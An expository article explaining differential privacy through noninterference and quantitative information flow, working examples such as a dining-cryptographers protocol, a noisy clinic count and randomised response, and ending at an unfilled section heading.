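# Differential privacy as quantitative noninterference: what its bounds on information leakage mean, and whether bounds on an AI's influence could mean as much

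## Noninterference, channels and differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation may change when one person's data change. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006, and its most prominent use is the release of tables from the 2020 United States census. Quantitative information flow, an older line of work in computer security, measures how much of a secret a program leaks, usually in bits. Both give a number, so a statistics office may announce that a release has "epsilon = 1", and a security analyst may report that a program leaks 0.6 bits.

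The operational meaning of a bound on information leakage is what it implies somebody can or cannot achieve. A person whose medical record went into a computation has little use for the number itself. She wants to know how much the published results improve a stranger's chance of guessing her diagnosis, or how much an insurer stands to gain from them. We can also ask for the operational meaning of a limit on how far an AI system's hidden objective may shift what its users believe.

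Both measures relax a stricter rule, under which the permitted leak is zero.

### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982. SRI, the Californian research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, explains it as the requirement that nothing one party does may influence what another later sees. Purdue University's lecture slides, *Noninterference*, go through the original definition, which concerns a machine that takes commands from several groups of users and shows them outputs. A group with secrets does not interfere with the remaining users if, for every history of commands, they would see the same outputs when the machine is rerun without that group's commands.

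Fredrikson's *Lecture Notes on Provable Privacy* defines noninterference for a program with a secret input and a public output: any two starting states that agree on everything public must lead to final states that agree on everything public. A program that always outputs 0 passes, but one that copies the secret to the output fails, and so does one that reveals only whether the secret is odd or even.

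Noninterference compares two runs that differ only in the secret, so no single run can violate it. Suppose a program outputs 7. Whether that reveals anything about the secret depends on what the program would have output if the secret had been different, which is why proofs in this field also tend to follow two runs side by side.

Most useful programs violate noninterference by design. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) gives two examples. A password checker has to reject a wrong password, and the rejection reveals one thing that the password is not. An election has to produce a tally, which depends on the secret votes. The census is another example, since a table that came out the same whatever households answered would be worthless. So the question of how much a program leaks has to replace the yes-or-no rule.

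### A program as a channel

To work out how much a program leaks, one can write it as a table with one row for each possible secret and one column for each output an outsider might observe. Each entry is the probability of that output given that secret, so each row adds up to 1. Information theorists call such a table a channel. If the program uses no randomness, each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

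Lecture slides from École Polytechnique contain a good small example, a protocol for sending a message without showing who sent it (a dining-cryptographers network). Ana and Ben toss a coin that only the two of them can see. Each announces the result as 0 or 1, except that whoever is sending the message announces the opposite. An outsider who hears two different announcements knows that somebody is sending, but not who. Now let the coin be biased, so that it lands on 0 two times in three:

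| Secret: the sender | Output: Ana 1, Ben 0 | Output: Ana 0, Ben 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Ben | 1/3 | 2/3 |

With a fair coin, all four entries would be 1/2. The two rows would be identical, so the outsider could learn nothing from the announcements about who the sender was. For a program that uses chance, noninterference means that all the rows are identical. With the biased coin the rows differ, so the announcements give the outsider some evidence about who the sender was.

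How much she learns depends on what she believed beforehand. Her prior is the probabilities she assigns to each possible secret before she sees the output, and her posterior is the probabilities she assigns afterwards. If she starts at even odds and the output is "Ana 1, Ben 0", she multiplies each prior probability by the matching entry in that output's column and rescales, which gives 2/3 for Ana and 1/3 for Ben.

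The vulnerability of a secret is the probability that the best single guess at it is right. Here it is 1/2 before the announcements and 2/3 afterwards, whichever output she hears. In general some outputs reveal more than others, so the later vulnerability is an average over outputs, calculated by finding the largest product of prior probability and table entry in each column and adding these products together. Min-entropy is the negative base-2 logarithm of vulnerability, and the min-entropy leakage is the amount by which it falls. This equals the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the later vulnerability to the earlier one. For the biased coin the ratio is 4/3 and the leakage is about 0.415 bits.

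If the analyst means min-entropy leakage, a leak of 0.6 bits multiplies the chance of a correct guess by 2^0.6, or about 1.52. Someone who would have been right one time in a thousand is now right about 1.5 times in a thousand.

Smith assumes that the secret is drawn from a publicly known prior distribution, so an observer with mistaken beliefs may do worse than the figure suggests. He also ignores how much computation the observer would need, so an output that determines the secret in principle counts as a full leak even if nobody could carry out the calculation.

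### Min-capacity

Leakage measured at a single prior can be misleading. Suppose the outsider starts out 80% sure that Ana is the sender. Hearing "Ana 1, Ben 0" raises her confidence to about 89%, and hearing "Ana 0, Ben 1" lowers it to 67%. Ana remains her best guess either way, so on average she is still right 80% of the time. The min-entropy leakage is therefore zero, even though the rows of the table differ and her beliefs changed.

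The remedy is to take the largest min-entropy leakage that the channel has under any prior, which is its min-capacity. As the slides from École Polytechnique note, this is zero if and only if all the rows are the same, so zero min-capacity and noninterference coincide. It is also easy to compute. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2015), in *On the information leakage of differentially-private mechanisms*, give the formula:

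min-capacity = log₂ (sum, over all outputs, of the largest entry in that output's column)

The channel reaches this value when the prior is uniform, that is, when all secrets are equally likely. In the average described above, each column contributes its largest product of prior and entry, which is at most the largest prior probability times the largest entry in the column. Dividing the average by the largest prior probability, which is the vulnerability at the start, therefore gives at most the sum of the column maxima. Under a uniform prior, every secret has the same prior probability, so the result equals that sum.

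The sum of the column maxima is the factor by which the chance of a right guess goes up. Taking the logarithm, a step that is easy to forget, expresses that factor in bits. For Ana and Ben, both column maxima are 2/3, so the factor is 4/3 and the min-capacity is again log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits.

If a program uses no randomness, every column contains a 1, so the sum is the number of possible outputs. A password checker has two outputs, so its min-capacity is 1 bit. With a million equally likely passwords, one test raises the chance of guessing correctly from one in a million to two in a million. In Smith's election, suppose six voters each choose between two candidates, independently and with equal probability. The chance of guessing all six votes correctly is 1/64 before the count. There are seven possible tallies, so the chance afterwards is 7/64, a leak of about 2.8 bits.

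### Why Smith counted guesses

When Smith wrote, the field was settling on a different measure, based on Shannon entropy, the average number of bits needed to transmit the secret with the most economical code. The leak was defined as the amount by which the output reduces this entropy. Others had already shown that, for programs without randomness, this leak is zero exactly when noninterference holds. Smith regarded that as only a sanity check. A measure of leakage is useful only if the differences between nonzero values also mean something for security, and he thought Shannon entropy failed this test because a secret can have very high entropy and still be easy to guess.

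He made the case with two programs that each take a secret 32-bit number, with every value equally likely. The all-or-nothing program publishes the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise publishes 1. The low-bits program always publishes the last five bits.

| Program | Shannon leak | Chance of guessing the secret afterwards | Min-entropy leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | about 4.17 bits | about 1 in 8 | about 29 bits |
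| Low-bits | 5 bits | 1 in 134,217,728 | 5 bits |

The all-or-nothing program reveals the complete secret one time in eight, while the low-bits program leaves 27 bits entirely unknown, yet the Shannon measure rates the low-bits program as the worse of the two. Fano's inequality, the standard link between Shannon entropy and guessing, does not fix this. For the low-bits program it guarantees only that a guesser fails at least 81% of the time, when in fact she succeeds about once in 134 million tries. Smith's remedy was to start with the guarantee and define the measure from it, instead of inventing a measure and then looking for a guarantee that it supports.

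This is hard to answer if the attacker gets one guess, but Smith acknowledged that she often gets something else. For example, a program that always publishes everything except the last three bits of the secret leaks 29 bits too, but it always leaves the observer with eight candidates. An attacker with eight guesses would much prefer this program. An attacker who sets off an alarm with any wrong guess would prefer the all-or-nothing program, because she can tell when it has revealed the secret and keep quiet otherwise. A single number cannot rank the two programs for both attackers, and later researchers introduced gain functions to include the attacker's aims in the measure.

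The leakage from one question also doesn't determine the leakage from many. Asking "is the secret equal to g?" leaks 1 bit when all secrets are equally likely, and so does asking "is the secret at most g?" with any g that leaves both answers possible. Twenty equality questions sort the secrets into at most 21 groups, so they raise the chance of a right guess at most 21-fold. Twenty well-chosen questions of the second kind raise it about a million-fold, because they perform a binary search.

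### Differential privacy

Statisticians came to the same problem because they want to publish facts about groups while hiding facts about individuals. This is hard because group facts can reveal individual ones. Suppose a company publishes only its head count and average salary. Ten employees earn 50,000 on average, an eleventh joins, and the average becomes 51,000. Anyone can then calculate the newcomer's salary, which is 11 × 51,000 − 10 × 50,000 = 61,000.

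Differential privacy deals with this by comparing neighbouring inputs, which differ in one protected respect, usually one person's record. Some definitions form a neighbour by adding or removing a record, and others by changing the value of one. Fredrikson uses the second kind, and Alvim and colleagues cover both by treating absence as another value a record can take.

A program satisfies epsilon-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring inputs x and x′ and every set S of outputs,

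P(output in S, given x) ≤ e^ε · P(output in S, given x′)

Since x and x′ can swap places, the limit holds in both directions. Each row of the table is now a whole database, and the entries of two neighbouring rows differ in any column by a factor of at most e to the power epsilon. That factor is about 1.1 for epsilon = 0.1 and 2.7 for epsilon = 1. For epsilon = 10 it is about 22,000, so the limit rules out almost nothing unless the output is extremely unlikely on the neighbouring input. If Ana and Ben count as neighbouring secrets, epsilon for their table is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, because the larger entry in each column is twice the smaller.

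Differential privacy is defined without a prior, so it is a property of the program alone and holds whatever the observer already knows from newspapers or other databases. It also applies to each output separately, however rare, whereas min-entropy leakage averages over outputs.

*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) explains the privacy guarantee in terms of an observer's errors. The observer sees the output and must decide which of two neighbouring databases produced it, say one in which a certain patient's record shows an illness and one in which it does not. If she is willing to report the illness wrongly 5% of the time, then at epsilon = 1 she can detect it when it is present at most 13.6% of the time, 2.7 times her false-alarm rate. Fredrikson gives the example of an insurer who reads a medical study and decides whom to turn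 away. If the insurer relies only on the study's results, and would have rejected a participant with probability 2% had her record been different, then at epsilon = 1 her actual record can raise that probability to at most 5.4%.

These are comparisons with a world in which her record was different, and they don't rule out learning about her in other ways. Alvim and colleagues point out that if an acquaintance knows she earns exactly the average salary in a database, publishing that average reveals her salary, even if she is not in the database.

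When chains of neighbours connect all the inputs, a program that satisfies differential privacy with a finite epsilon must use randomness unless its output is constant. A program without randomness gives each output a probability of either 0 or 1. No finite factor turns 0 into 1, so changing one record can never change the output, and neither can any series of such changes.

When epsilon is 0, the factor e^ε is 1, so the probability of any output given x is at most its probability given x′, and vice versa. Neighbouring databases therefore have equal rows. Changing one record at a time turns any database into any other of the same size, and each change leaves the row the same, so all rows of the table are identical. This is noninterference for programs that use chance. Differential privacy with a positive epsilon relaxes that rule by a stated amount.

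The argument works only if a chain of neighbouring databases connects the two being compared. Suppose databases may vary in size but neighbours differ only in the value of one record. Changing values never turns a database of ten records into one of eleven, so a program that publishes the exact number of records satisfies the definition at epsilon = 0. This choice of neighbours therefore doesn't protect the number of participants, which might be sensitive for a clinic with very few patients.

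## A program that publishes a noisy count

A clinic wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease. Publishing the exact number would violate differential privacy at every finite epsilon, since it involves no randomness. The clinic's program therefore counts the patients with the disease, adds a random whole number (possibly negative), and publishes the result. Two databases are neighbours here if they differ in the value of one patient's record, so the true counts of neighbours differ by at most 1.

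Ghosh, Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2008), in *Universally Utility-Maximizing Privacy Mechanisms*, define a suitable distribution for the noise, the two-sided geometric distribution. With α standing for e^(−ε), the noise takes each whole number z with probability

P(noise = z) = (1 − α)/(1 + α) · α^|z|

At epsilon = ln 2, α is 1/2 and the formula becomes 1/3 · (1/2)^|z|. The noise is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, and +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each. The probability keeps halving with each further step away from 0. This gives the following rows for true counts of 5 and 6:

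| Published number | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count 5 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/24 |
| True count 6 | 1/24 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

The program is exactly twice as likely to publish any given number up to 5 if the true count is 5 than if it is 6, and the reverse holds for any number from 6 upwards. This pattern continues beyond both ends of the table, so no ratio exceeds 2, which is e^ε. The same limit holds for any set of outputs, since the probability of a set is the sum of the probabilities of the outputs in it.

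Suppose someone knows every diagnosis except one, so she knows the true count is either 5 or 6. Only one fact about the published number helps her decide between them, which is whether it is at most 5 or at least 6, and it falls on the correct side two times in three. She is in the same position as the outsider listening to Ana and Ben with their biased coin.

The program publishes the exact count one time in three and comes within 2 of it five times in six. These figures don't depend on the number of patients, so the noise matters less in a large hospital than in a small clinic. The guarantee does depend on how much one person can change the true answer. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016) state the general rule for this noise, which they call discrete Laplace noise, in *Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings*: if one record can change the answer by up to k, the guarantee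 holds with k times epsilon. If the clinic counted visits, and one patient could have made ten of them, the same noise would only limit the ratio to 2^10, or 1,024.

### Counts further apart

The clinic publishes the number 5 with probability 1/3 if the true count is 5, 1/6 if it is 6, 1/12 if it is 7, and half as much again for each further step. If two true counts differ by d, the ratio between their probabilities of producing the same published number is at most 2^d, because that number can be at most d steps further from one count than from the other. For true counts of 5 and 15, the ratio can reach 1,024.

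Alvim and colleagues derive the corresponding limit for every differentially private program. Changing one record multiplies the probability of an output by at most e^ε, so changing d records, one at a time, multiplies it by at most e^(εd). For a family of four, the clinic's program gives a factor of at most 16. The actual factor can be smaller, because two databases with the same number of ill patients have identical rows, even if the ill patients in one are all healthy in the other.

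Ghosh and colleagues give an example of how little protection may remain at large distances. Suppose a clinic has 21 patients, and an observer knows that either all of them are infected or none are. If she reads any published number of 11 or more as "all" and anything lower as "none", she is wrong only once in 3,072 times. Noninterference would forbid this inference, but a health official who wants to detect an outbreak depends on it.

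### Two runs side by side

One can prove the guarantee without writing out the table, by imagining two runs of the program. In the left run the true count is 5, and in the right run it is 6. Whenever the left run draws the noise value z, let the right run draw z − 1. Both runs then publish the same number, 5 + z. The two noise values are one step apart, so their probabilities differ by a factor of exactly 2. Each value on the left has its own partner on the right, so we can add up the probabilities of all the noise values that lead to a set S of published numbers, which gives

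P(output in S, given 5) ≤ 2 · P(output in S, given 6)

Swapping the two runs gives the inequality in the other direction. If two neighbours have the same true count, both runs can use the same noise, so each output is equally likely in both.

The same method proves noninterference for programs that make random choices. In Ana and Ben's protocol with a fair coin, we can pair the run in which Ana is the sender and the coin shows 0 with the run in which Ben is the sender and the coin shows 1. In both, Ana announces 1 and Ben announces 0. The remaining two runs match in the same way. Because the coin is fair, paired runs are equally likely, so the outsider learns nothing about who the sender is. With the biased coin, the same pairing matches a result of probability 2/3 with one of probability 1/3, so their probabilities differ by a factor of 2.

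Probability theorists call such a pairing of random runs a coupling, or an approximate coupling if the paired runs can differ in probability. According to *Advanced Probabilistic Couplings for Differential Privacy* (2016), differential privacy is equivalent to the existence of a particular kind of approximate coupling. So in principle, every differentially private program has a proof of this sort.

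### Checking the proof by computer

The two-run argument follows the program line by line, so a computer can check it. Jason Reed and Benjamin Pierce designed a type system to do this in 2010. Each function's type records how far its result can move when its input moves by one step. The checker combines these figures as it goes through the program, and a program that passes has a proven epsilon.

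A relational program logic is a set of rules for reasoning about two runs together. Each statement has the form "if the inputs are related like this, the outputs will be related like that, with this much privacy loss". Ordinary commands add no privacy loss. Adding noise to two numbers that lie k apart lets the proof treat the results as equal, with a privacy loss of k times epsilon. If the outputs are equal at the end, the total privacy loss is the epsilon of the whole program. Barthe and co-authors developed one such logic, apRHL, and *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) later derived the pen-and-paper method of approximate couplings from its rules. The proof's writer still has to choose the pairing, and software such as the proof assistant EasyCrypt then verifies each step.

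Tools built for noninterference are also useful here because they track which outputs depend on which secrets. Birgisson, Abadi and McSherry (2011), in *Position Paper*, found that when secret data affect a program's output only through a small set of operations already known to be private, tracking the flow of information in the program is no harder than ordinary dependency tracking.

McIver and Morgan (2019), in *Proving that Programs are Differentially Private*, instead express the property as a bet. An observer sees the published number and may then decline to bet or pick two neighbouring secrets, say counts of 5 and 6. If she picks these, she wins 1 if the true count is 5, loses e^ε if it is 6, and breaks even otherwise. A table of the observer's gain from each action for each value of the secret is a gain function. McIver and Morgan reverse the signs and call it a loss function. They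 prove that if all secrets are equally likely beforehand, a program satisfies epsilon-differential privacy exactly when she never has a bet with a positive expected gain, whatever the output.

After the clinic publishes the number 5, a true count of 5 is twice as likely as a true count of 6. At epsilon = ln 2, an observer who bets on 5 against 6 wins 1 twice as often as she loses 2, so she breaks even. If the clinic had claimed epsilon = ln 1.5, she would lose only 1.5 at a time and make a profit, which would refute the claim. The proof uses equal starting probabilities only to make the ratios between her posterior probabilities the same as the ratios in the table, so the conclusion concerns the program itself and holds for observers with any other prior. McIver and Morgan carry out such checks with Kuifje, an interpreter that calculates an observer's posterior after each possible output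 of a small program.

### What differential privacy keeps of noninterference

Fredrikson writes both noninterference and differential privacy as conditions on every pair of related inputs, but noninterference relates any two secrets, while differential privacy relates only neighbours. If chains of neighbours connect all the inputs, this difference matters only when epsilon is positive. For example, if each step can change an output's probability by up to a factor of 2, the changes can build up along a chain, so an observer may be able to tell distant inputs apart.

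Like noninterference, differential privacy makes no assumption about the observer. Suppose a nurse's remark has led the observer to think that a count of 5 is nine times as likely as a count of 6. Whatever number the clinic publishes, the observer's odds either double to 18 to 1 or halve to 4.5 to 1. Someone who started at even odds ends at 2 to 1 one way or the other. In both cases the odds change by at most a factor of two, and greater computing power cannot raise that limit. *On the ‘Semantics’ of Differential Privacy* (2008) gives a precise Bayesian version of the guarantee that allows for any side information.

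### Post-processing

The published number may be negative or larger than the total number of patients. To avoid this, the clinic can replace negative numbers with 0 and numbers above the total with the total. This post-processing doesn't weaken the guarantee, nor does any other calculation that uses only the output.

To prove this, let g be the calculation and T any set of final results. Let S be the set of all outputs that g turns into a result in T. The final result is in T exactly when the original output is in S, so for neighbouring inputs x and x′

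P(g(output) in T, given x) = P(output in S, given x) ≤ e^ε · P(output in S, given x′) = e^ε · P(g(output) in T, given x′)

Fredrikson's version of the proof considers a single output and its result. Using the set S also covers calculations that give many outputs the same result, as the clinic does with negative numbers. If g uses randomness, we can treat its coins as tossed in advance. The inequality holds however the coins fall, and the coins don't depend on the data, so it also holds on average. The function g can be a line of code or a reader forming a belief, provided that she has no other access to the data.

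For a group of five people, the corrected program publishes 0 with probability 2/3 if nobody is ill and 1/3 if one person is, so the ratio is still 2. McIver and Morgan's framework also helps explain why. They show that if one program never gives any observer a higher expected gain than another does, whatever her prior and gain function, it satisfies the same epsilon bound. An observer with the original output could do the post-processing herself, so seeing only the final result cannot increase her expected gain.

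The proof fails if the calculation uses the data again. Suppose the clinic reruns the program until the result is within 1 of the true count. If the true count is 5, the clinic publishes 4 with probability 1/4, but if the true count is 6, it never publishes 4. No finite epsilon bounds the ratio of these probabilities, even though each run of the program was private on its own.

Ghosh and colleagues also used post-processing to show that two-sided geometric noise is the best choice for a count. Readers differ in what they already believe and in how much they lose from an error. If a reader reinterprets the noisy count in light of these, as the observer of the 21 patients did, her expected loss is as low as under any program with the same epsilon, including one designed for her. The theorem assumes only that her loss never falls as the error grows.

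This result is specific to counts. Alvim and colleagues consider a program that reports which of six cities gave a candidate the most votes, where changing one vote could turn any answer into any other. If epsilon is ln 2 and all cities are equally likely, a reader can guess the right city 22% of the time when the program uses an adapted form of geometric noise, and 29% of the time when it reports the right city with probability 2/7 and each of the others with probability 1/7.

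### Repeated queries

If the clinic runs its program twice with fresh noise and publishes both results, the ratios multiply. The results 5 and then 4 have probability 1/3 · 1/6 = 1/18 if the true count is 5, and 1/6 · 1/12 = 1/72 if it is 6. The ratio is 4, which is e to the power 2 ln 2. The composition rule states that publishing the outputs of several differentially private programs satisfies differential privacy with an epsilon equal to the sum of theirs. The rule still holds if someone chooses each program after seeing the earlier outputs, because each program's limit holds whatever those outputs were.

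Twenty noisy counts of the same patients can together produce a ratio of about a million. An organisation that wants to keep a fixed limit therefore has to add up the epsilons of its answers about a database, and stop answering once the total reaches that limit.

When questions concern separate groups of people, their epsilons need not be added if neighbours differ by the addition or removal of a record, since each person affects only one answer. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions* (Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can fail if neighbours differ by a change in one record. For example, suppose the clinic publishes a noisy count for each district, and a patient's district is part of her record. Changing her district can lower one count and raise another, so the epsilons of the two counts add up to 2 ln 2. If the clinic instead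 publishes the exact number of patients in each district, no finite epsilon covers the whole set. An exact head count satisfies the definition at epsilon = 0 when only the values in records can change, but a change of district alters two of these head counts with certainty.

The sum of the epsilons can also be much too high. Barthe and colleagues analyse an algorithm that goes through a list of counting questions and reports the first one whose answer is above a threshold. It adds noise to the threshold with a privacy loss of ε/2 per step, and fresh noise to each answer with a privacy loss of ε/4 per step. The composition rule gives a total that grows with the length of the list, but the true figure is ε for a list of any length.

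A two-run argument shows why. If the left run reports question 8, we can pair it with a right run whose noisy threshold is 1 higher, which adds ε/2 to the privacy bound. For questions 1 to 7, both runs use the same noise, which adds nothing. The right run's noisy answers are then at most 1 higher than the left run's, and its threshold is exactly 1 higher, so it also passes over these questions. For question 8, we choose the noise so that the right run's noisy answer is exactly 1 higher than the left run's. The true answers differ by at most 1, so this shifts the noise by at most two steps and adds at most ε/2. Both runs now report question 8, and the total bound is at most ε. Handwritten proofs for this algorithm are easy to get wrong, and some of its variants are not private, so there is good reason to have a computer check the proofs.

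### Composition for leakage

Alvim and colleagues remarked in 2015 that quantitative information flow had no equally neat rule for combining leaks. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, show why min-entropy leakages can't simply be added. Suppose a test reports a yes-or-no secret correctly 90% of the time, and an observer is 90% sure beforehand that the answer is yes. Like the outsider who was 80% sure about Ana, she cannot improve her guess with a single result, since even a no only makes the two answers equally likely, so the leakage is zero. But if two independent results are both no, she should change her guess, and with two results she is right 97.2% of the time. Two results that each leak nothing alone therefore leak log₂ 1.08, or about 0.11 bits, together.

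Kawamoto and colleagues prove that the total leakage from independent runs on the same secret is at most the sum of the separate leaks plus a term that depends on the prior. This term is the base-2 logarithm of the most likely secret's probability divided by the least likely secret's, leaving out secrets with probability zero. In the example it is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, which makes the bound far too loose to be useful because a yes-or-no secret contains at most 1 bit.

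Under a uniform prior the extra term is zero, so the min-capacity of two independent runs is at most the sum of their separate min-capacities. Kawamoto and colleagues credit this rule to a 2013 paper, which predates Alvim and colleagues' article. The rule can overstate the leak. For example, the 90% test has a min-capacity of about 0.85 bits, and two such tests together have the same min-capacity as one, because an observer who starts at even odds gains nothing on average from a second result.

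These rules for leakage require the runs to use independent randomness. Suppose one program publishes a random bit and another publishes whether the secret bit differs from it. Either output alone leaks nothing, but together they reveal the secret. The composition rule for differential privacy excludes this case because it requires the second program to satisfy its limit for every fixed value of the first output. Once the random bit is fixed, the second program's output reveals the secret, so the program has no finite epsilon.

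## One person's randomised answer to a yes-or-no question

If an interviewer asks people whether they take illegal drugs, some will refuse to answer and others will lie. Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, argued that she could remove the resulting bias by letting people randomise their answers. In one version, the respondent tosses a coin that the interviewer cannot see. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. Her answer is therefore true with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4:

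| Secret: the truth | Output: "yes" | Output: "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| No | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The larger entry in each column is three times the smaller, so epsilon is ln 3, or about 1.10. In general, reversing a yes-or-no answer with probability 1/(e^ε + 1) satisfies epsilon-differential privacy (Bailie and Gong 2023, *Differential Privacy*).

The clinic in the previous section had to hold every patient's true diagnosis before it could add noise to the count. Here the respondent adds the noise herself, so the interviewer never has the true answer and nobody can steal it from the interviewer's files. Computer scientists call this local differential privacy. *Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has used it in Chrome, Apple in its operating systems and Microsoft in Windows 10.

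The interviewer can still estimate how common drug use is. If a share s of the respondents take drugs, she should expect about 1/4 + s/2 of them to say "yes". If 400 out of 1,000 say "yes", her estimate of s is 2 × (0.4 − 0.25), or 30%. Its standard error is about 3 percentage points, roughly twice what it would be if all 1,000 had answered a direct question honestly. Bailie and Gong stress that the limits on learning from private data apply to honest analysts as well as to snoops. The interviewer can learn no more from a single answer than a blackmailer could, but she has a thousand answers and only wants to know about the group.

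### The most that one person's answer can leak

Suppose the interviewer thinks a respondent's true answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Before hearing the response, she has a 1/2 chance of guessing the truth. Afterwards, her best strategy is to believe what she heard, which gives her a 3/4 chance of being right. Her chance of guessing correctly has risen by a factor of 1.5, so the min-entropy leakage is log₂ 1.5, or 0.585 bits. The prior is uniform, so this is also the min-capacity.

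Another program with the same epsilon might conceivably leak more about her answer. To see that none can, take any program that satisfies epsilon-differential privacy and hold everyone's record fixed except one person's. If her record has v possible values, the table has v rows, and any two of them are neighbours because they differ only in her record. Let m be the largest entry in some column. Each of the other v − 1 entries in that column is at least m/e^ε, so the column adds up to at least

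m + (v − 1) · m/e^ε = m · (v − 1 + e^ε)/e^ε

Now add up all the columns. Each row sums to 1, so the whole table sums to v, and therefore

v ≥ (sum of the column maxima) · (v − 1 + e^ε)/e^ε

Rearranging this and taking logarithms gives the one-person leakage bound:

min-capacity ≤ log₂ ( v · e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε) )

Alvim and colleagues derive the same bound from a more general theorem about networks of neighbouring databases. They point out that the bound doesn't depend on how many other people are in the database or on what their records contain. It holds even if the observer already knows all of those records.

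With two possible values and epsilon = ln 3, the expression inside the logarithm is 2 × 3/(1 + 3) = 1.5, so randomised response leaks exactly as much as the bound permits.

The same is possible for questions with more than two answers. In generalised randomised response, the respondent gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(v − 1 + e^ε) and each of the other answers with probability 1/(v − 1 + e^ε). Every column then has one large entry, and all the others are smaller by a factor of exactly e^ε, so each "at least" in the proof becomes an equality. In an example from Gonze and colleagues with three possible answers and ε = ln 2, the respondent tells the truth half the time and gives each false answer a quarter of the time. An observer who starts with no idea of the true answer can then guess it correctly half the time instead of a third of the time, again a factor of 1.5.

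The clinic's noisy count also reaches the bound for a single patient if the observer knows all the other diagnoses. At epsilon = ln 2, the observer has a two-in-three chance of being right, the highest the formula allows for two values.

### A quicker argument and a looser bound

There is a shorter way to get a bound, but the result is weaker. By Bayes' rule, seeing an output multiplies the probability of a value by

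P(output, given that value) / P(output)

The denominator is an average of the entries in the output's column, weighted by the prior. Each entry is at least the numerator divided by e^ε, so the average is too, and the ratio is at most e^ε. Since no value's probability can rise by more than this factor, the chance of a right guess can't either, so the leakage is at most log₂ e^ε.

Alvim and colleagues compare the two bounds for a database about a disease. Each person has the disease, doesn't have it or is absent from the database, so v is 3. At epsilon = 1.35, the quicker argument gives a bound of 1.95 bits, while the one-person bound is 0.98 bits. An observer who considers the three possibilities equally likely has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly before seeing the answer. Under the looser bound, this chance could rise by a factor of 3.86, to 129%, which is impossible. The one-person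 bound limits it to 66%, which generalised randomised response achieves.

The two bounds get closer as the number of possible values grows. If the secret is a birthday, with 365 equally likely dates, and epsilon is ln 3, the one-person bound is 1.577 bits and the looser one is 1.585 bits. This is much more than the 0.585 bits that leak from the yes-or-no question, because the observer's chance of guessing the birthday nearly triples, from 0.27% to 0.82%, while the interviewer's chance of guessing the answer rises only by half, from 50% to 75%. But the interviewer is still far more likely to be right, so we need an observer's starting chance as well as the number of bits to work out how likely she is to know the secret.

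### What a particular answer reveals

Min-entropy leakage averages over outputs, but a respondent who has just said "yes" may care more about what that particular answer does to her. Bayes' rule gives the interviewer's new odds:

odds of yes against no, afterwards = odds beforehand × P(output, given yes) / P(output, given no)

Differential privacy keeps the last ratio between e^(−ε) and e^ε for every output. Seeing any output therefore changes the odds between any two values of one person's record by at most a factor of e^ε in either direction, a limit called the odds bound.

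Suppose the interviewer believes there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the respondent takes drugs. At epsilon = ln 3, a "yes" changes the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. A "no" changes them to 1 to 27, or about 3.6%. The respondent can work out both figures before she agrees to take part if she has some idea of what the interviewer already thinks.

The two outputs of randomised response are equally revealing, so averaging over them hides no difference between them. Outputs vary in how much they reveal under the method that Gonze and colleagues call symmetric unary encoding, on which Google built RAPPOR, its system for collecting data from Chrome. For a yes-or-no question, the method works like a form with one box for each answer. The respondent ticks the true answer and leaves the other box blank. She then reverses each box independently with probability 1/(e^(ε/2) + 1), which is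 about 37% at epsilon = ln 3.

If exactly one box has a tick at the end, the odds move by a factor of 3 towards that answer. If both boxes or neither have a tick, which happens 46% of the time, the form is equally likely whichever answer is true, so the interviewer learns nothing from it. The largest ratio is still 3, so epsilon is the same as for the coin tosses. But an interviewer who starts at even odds guesses correctly 63% of the time instead of 75%, and the leakage is 0.34 bits instead of 0.585.

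Gonze and colleagues argue that comparing methods by epsilon alone is misleading for this reason. They also found a mistake in an earlier formula for an attacker's success rate against a related method. In this method, the respondent picks a random rule that turns each possible answer into a code, announces the rule, and then randomises her code. For a yes-or-no question with codes 0 and 1 and epsilon = ln 3, the earlier formula gives a success rate of 75%. The correct rate is 62.5%, because half of the possible rules give "yes" and "no" the same code, and the attacker then learns nothing.

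When an interviewer repeats the question, her average accuracy can also differ from how sure she is after a particular set of answers. Suppose the respondent answers three times, with fresh coin tosses each time. The epsilons add up to 3 ln 3, so the odds can move by a factor of up to 27. An interviewer who starts at even odds becomes 96% sure if all three answers agree, which happens 44% of the time, but only 75% sure if they split two to one. On average she is right 84% of the time, which is below the 96% allowed by the one-person bound for the total epsilon.

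Max-case leakage measures leakage at the single most revealing output, rather than averaging over outputs. Gonze and colleagues show that its largest possible value, over all priors and all aims the observer may have, is log₂ e^ε when epsilon is the smallest value the program satisfies. The looser bound of the previous section is therefore an exact limit on how much any one output can raise the probability of any one value. The increase comes closest to this limit when the value was unlikely to begin with. At epsilon = ln 3, if the prior probability that someone's true answer is "yes" is 1%, a reported "yes" raises it to 2.9%, almost three times as high.

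Alvim and colleagues suggest that an average measure of leakage may suit a company, which can spread the cost of occasional incidents, while differential privacy suits an individual, for whom a single breach may be serious. Differential privacy is also the stronger guarantee, because a limit on every output implies a limit on the average. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2010) show in *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* that the reverse doesn't hold.

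### Reading a published epsilon

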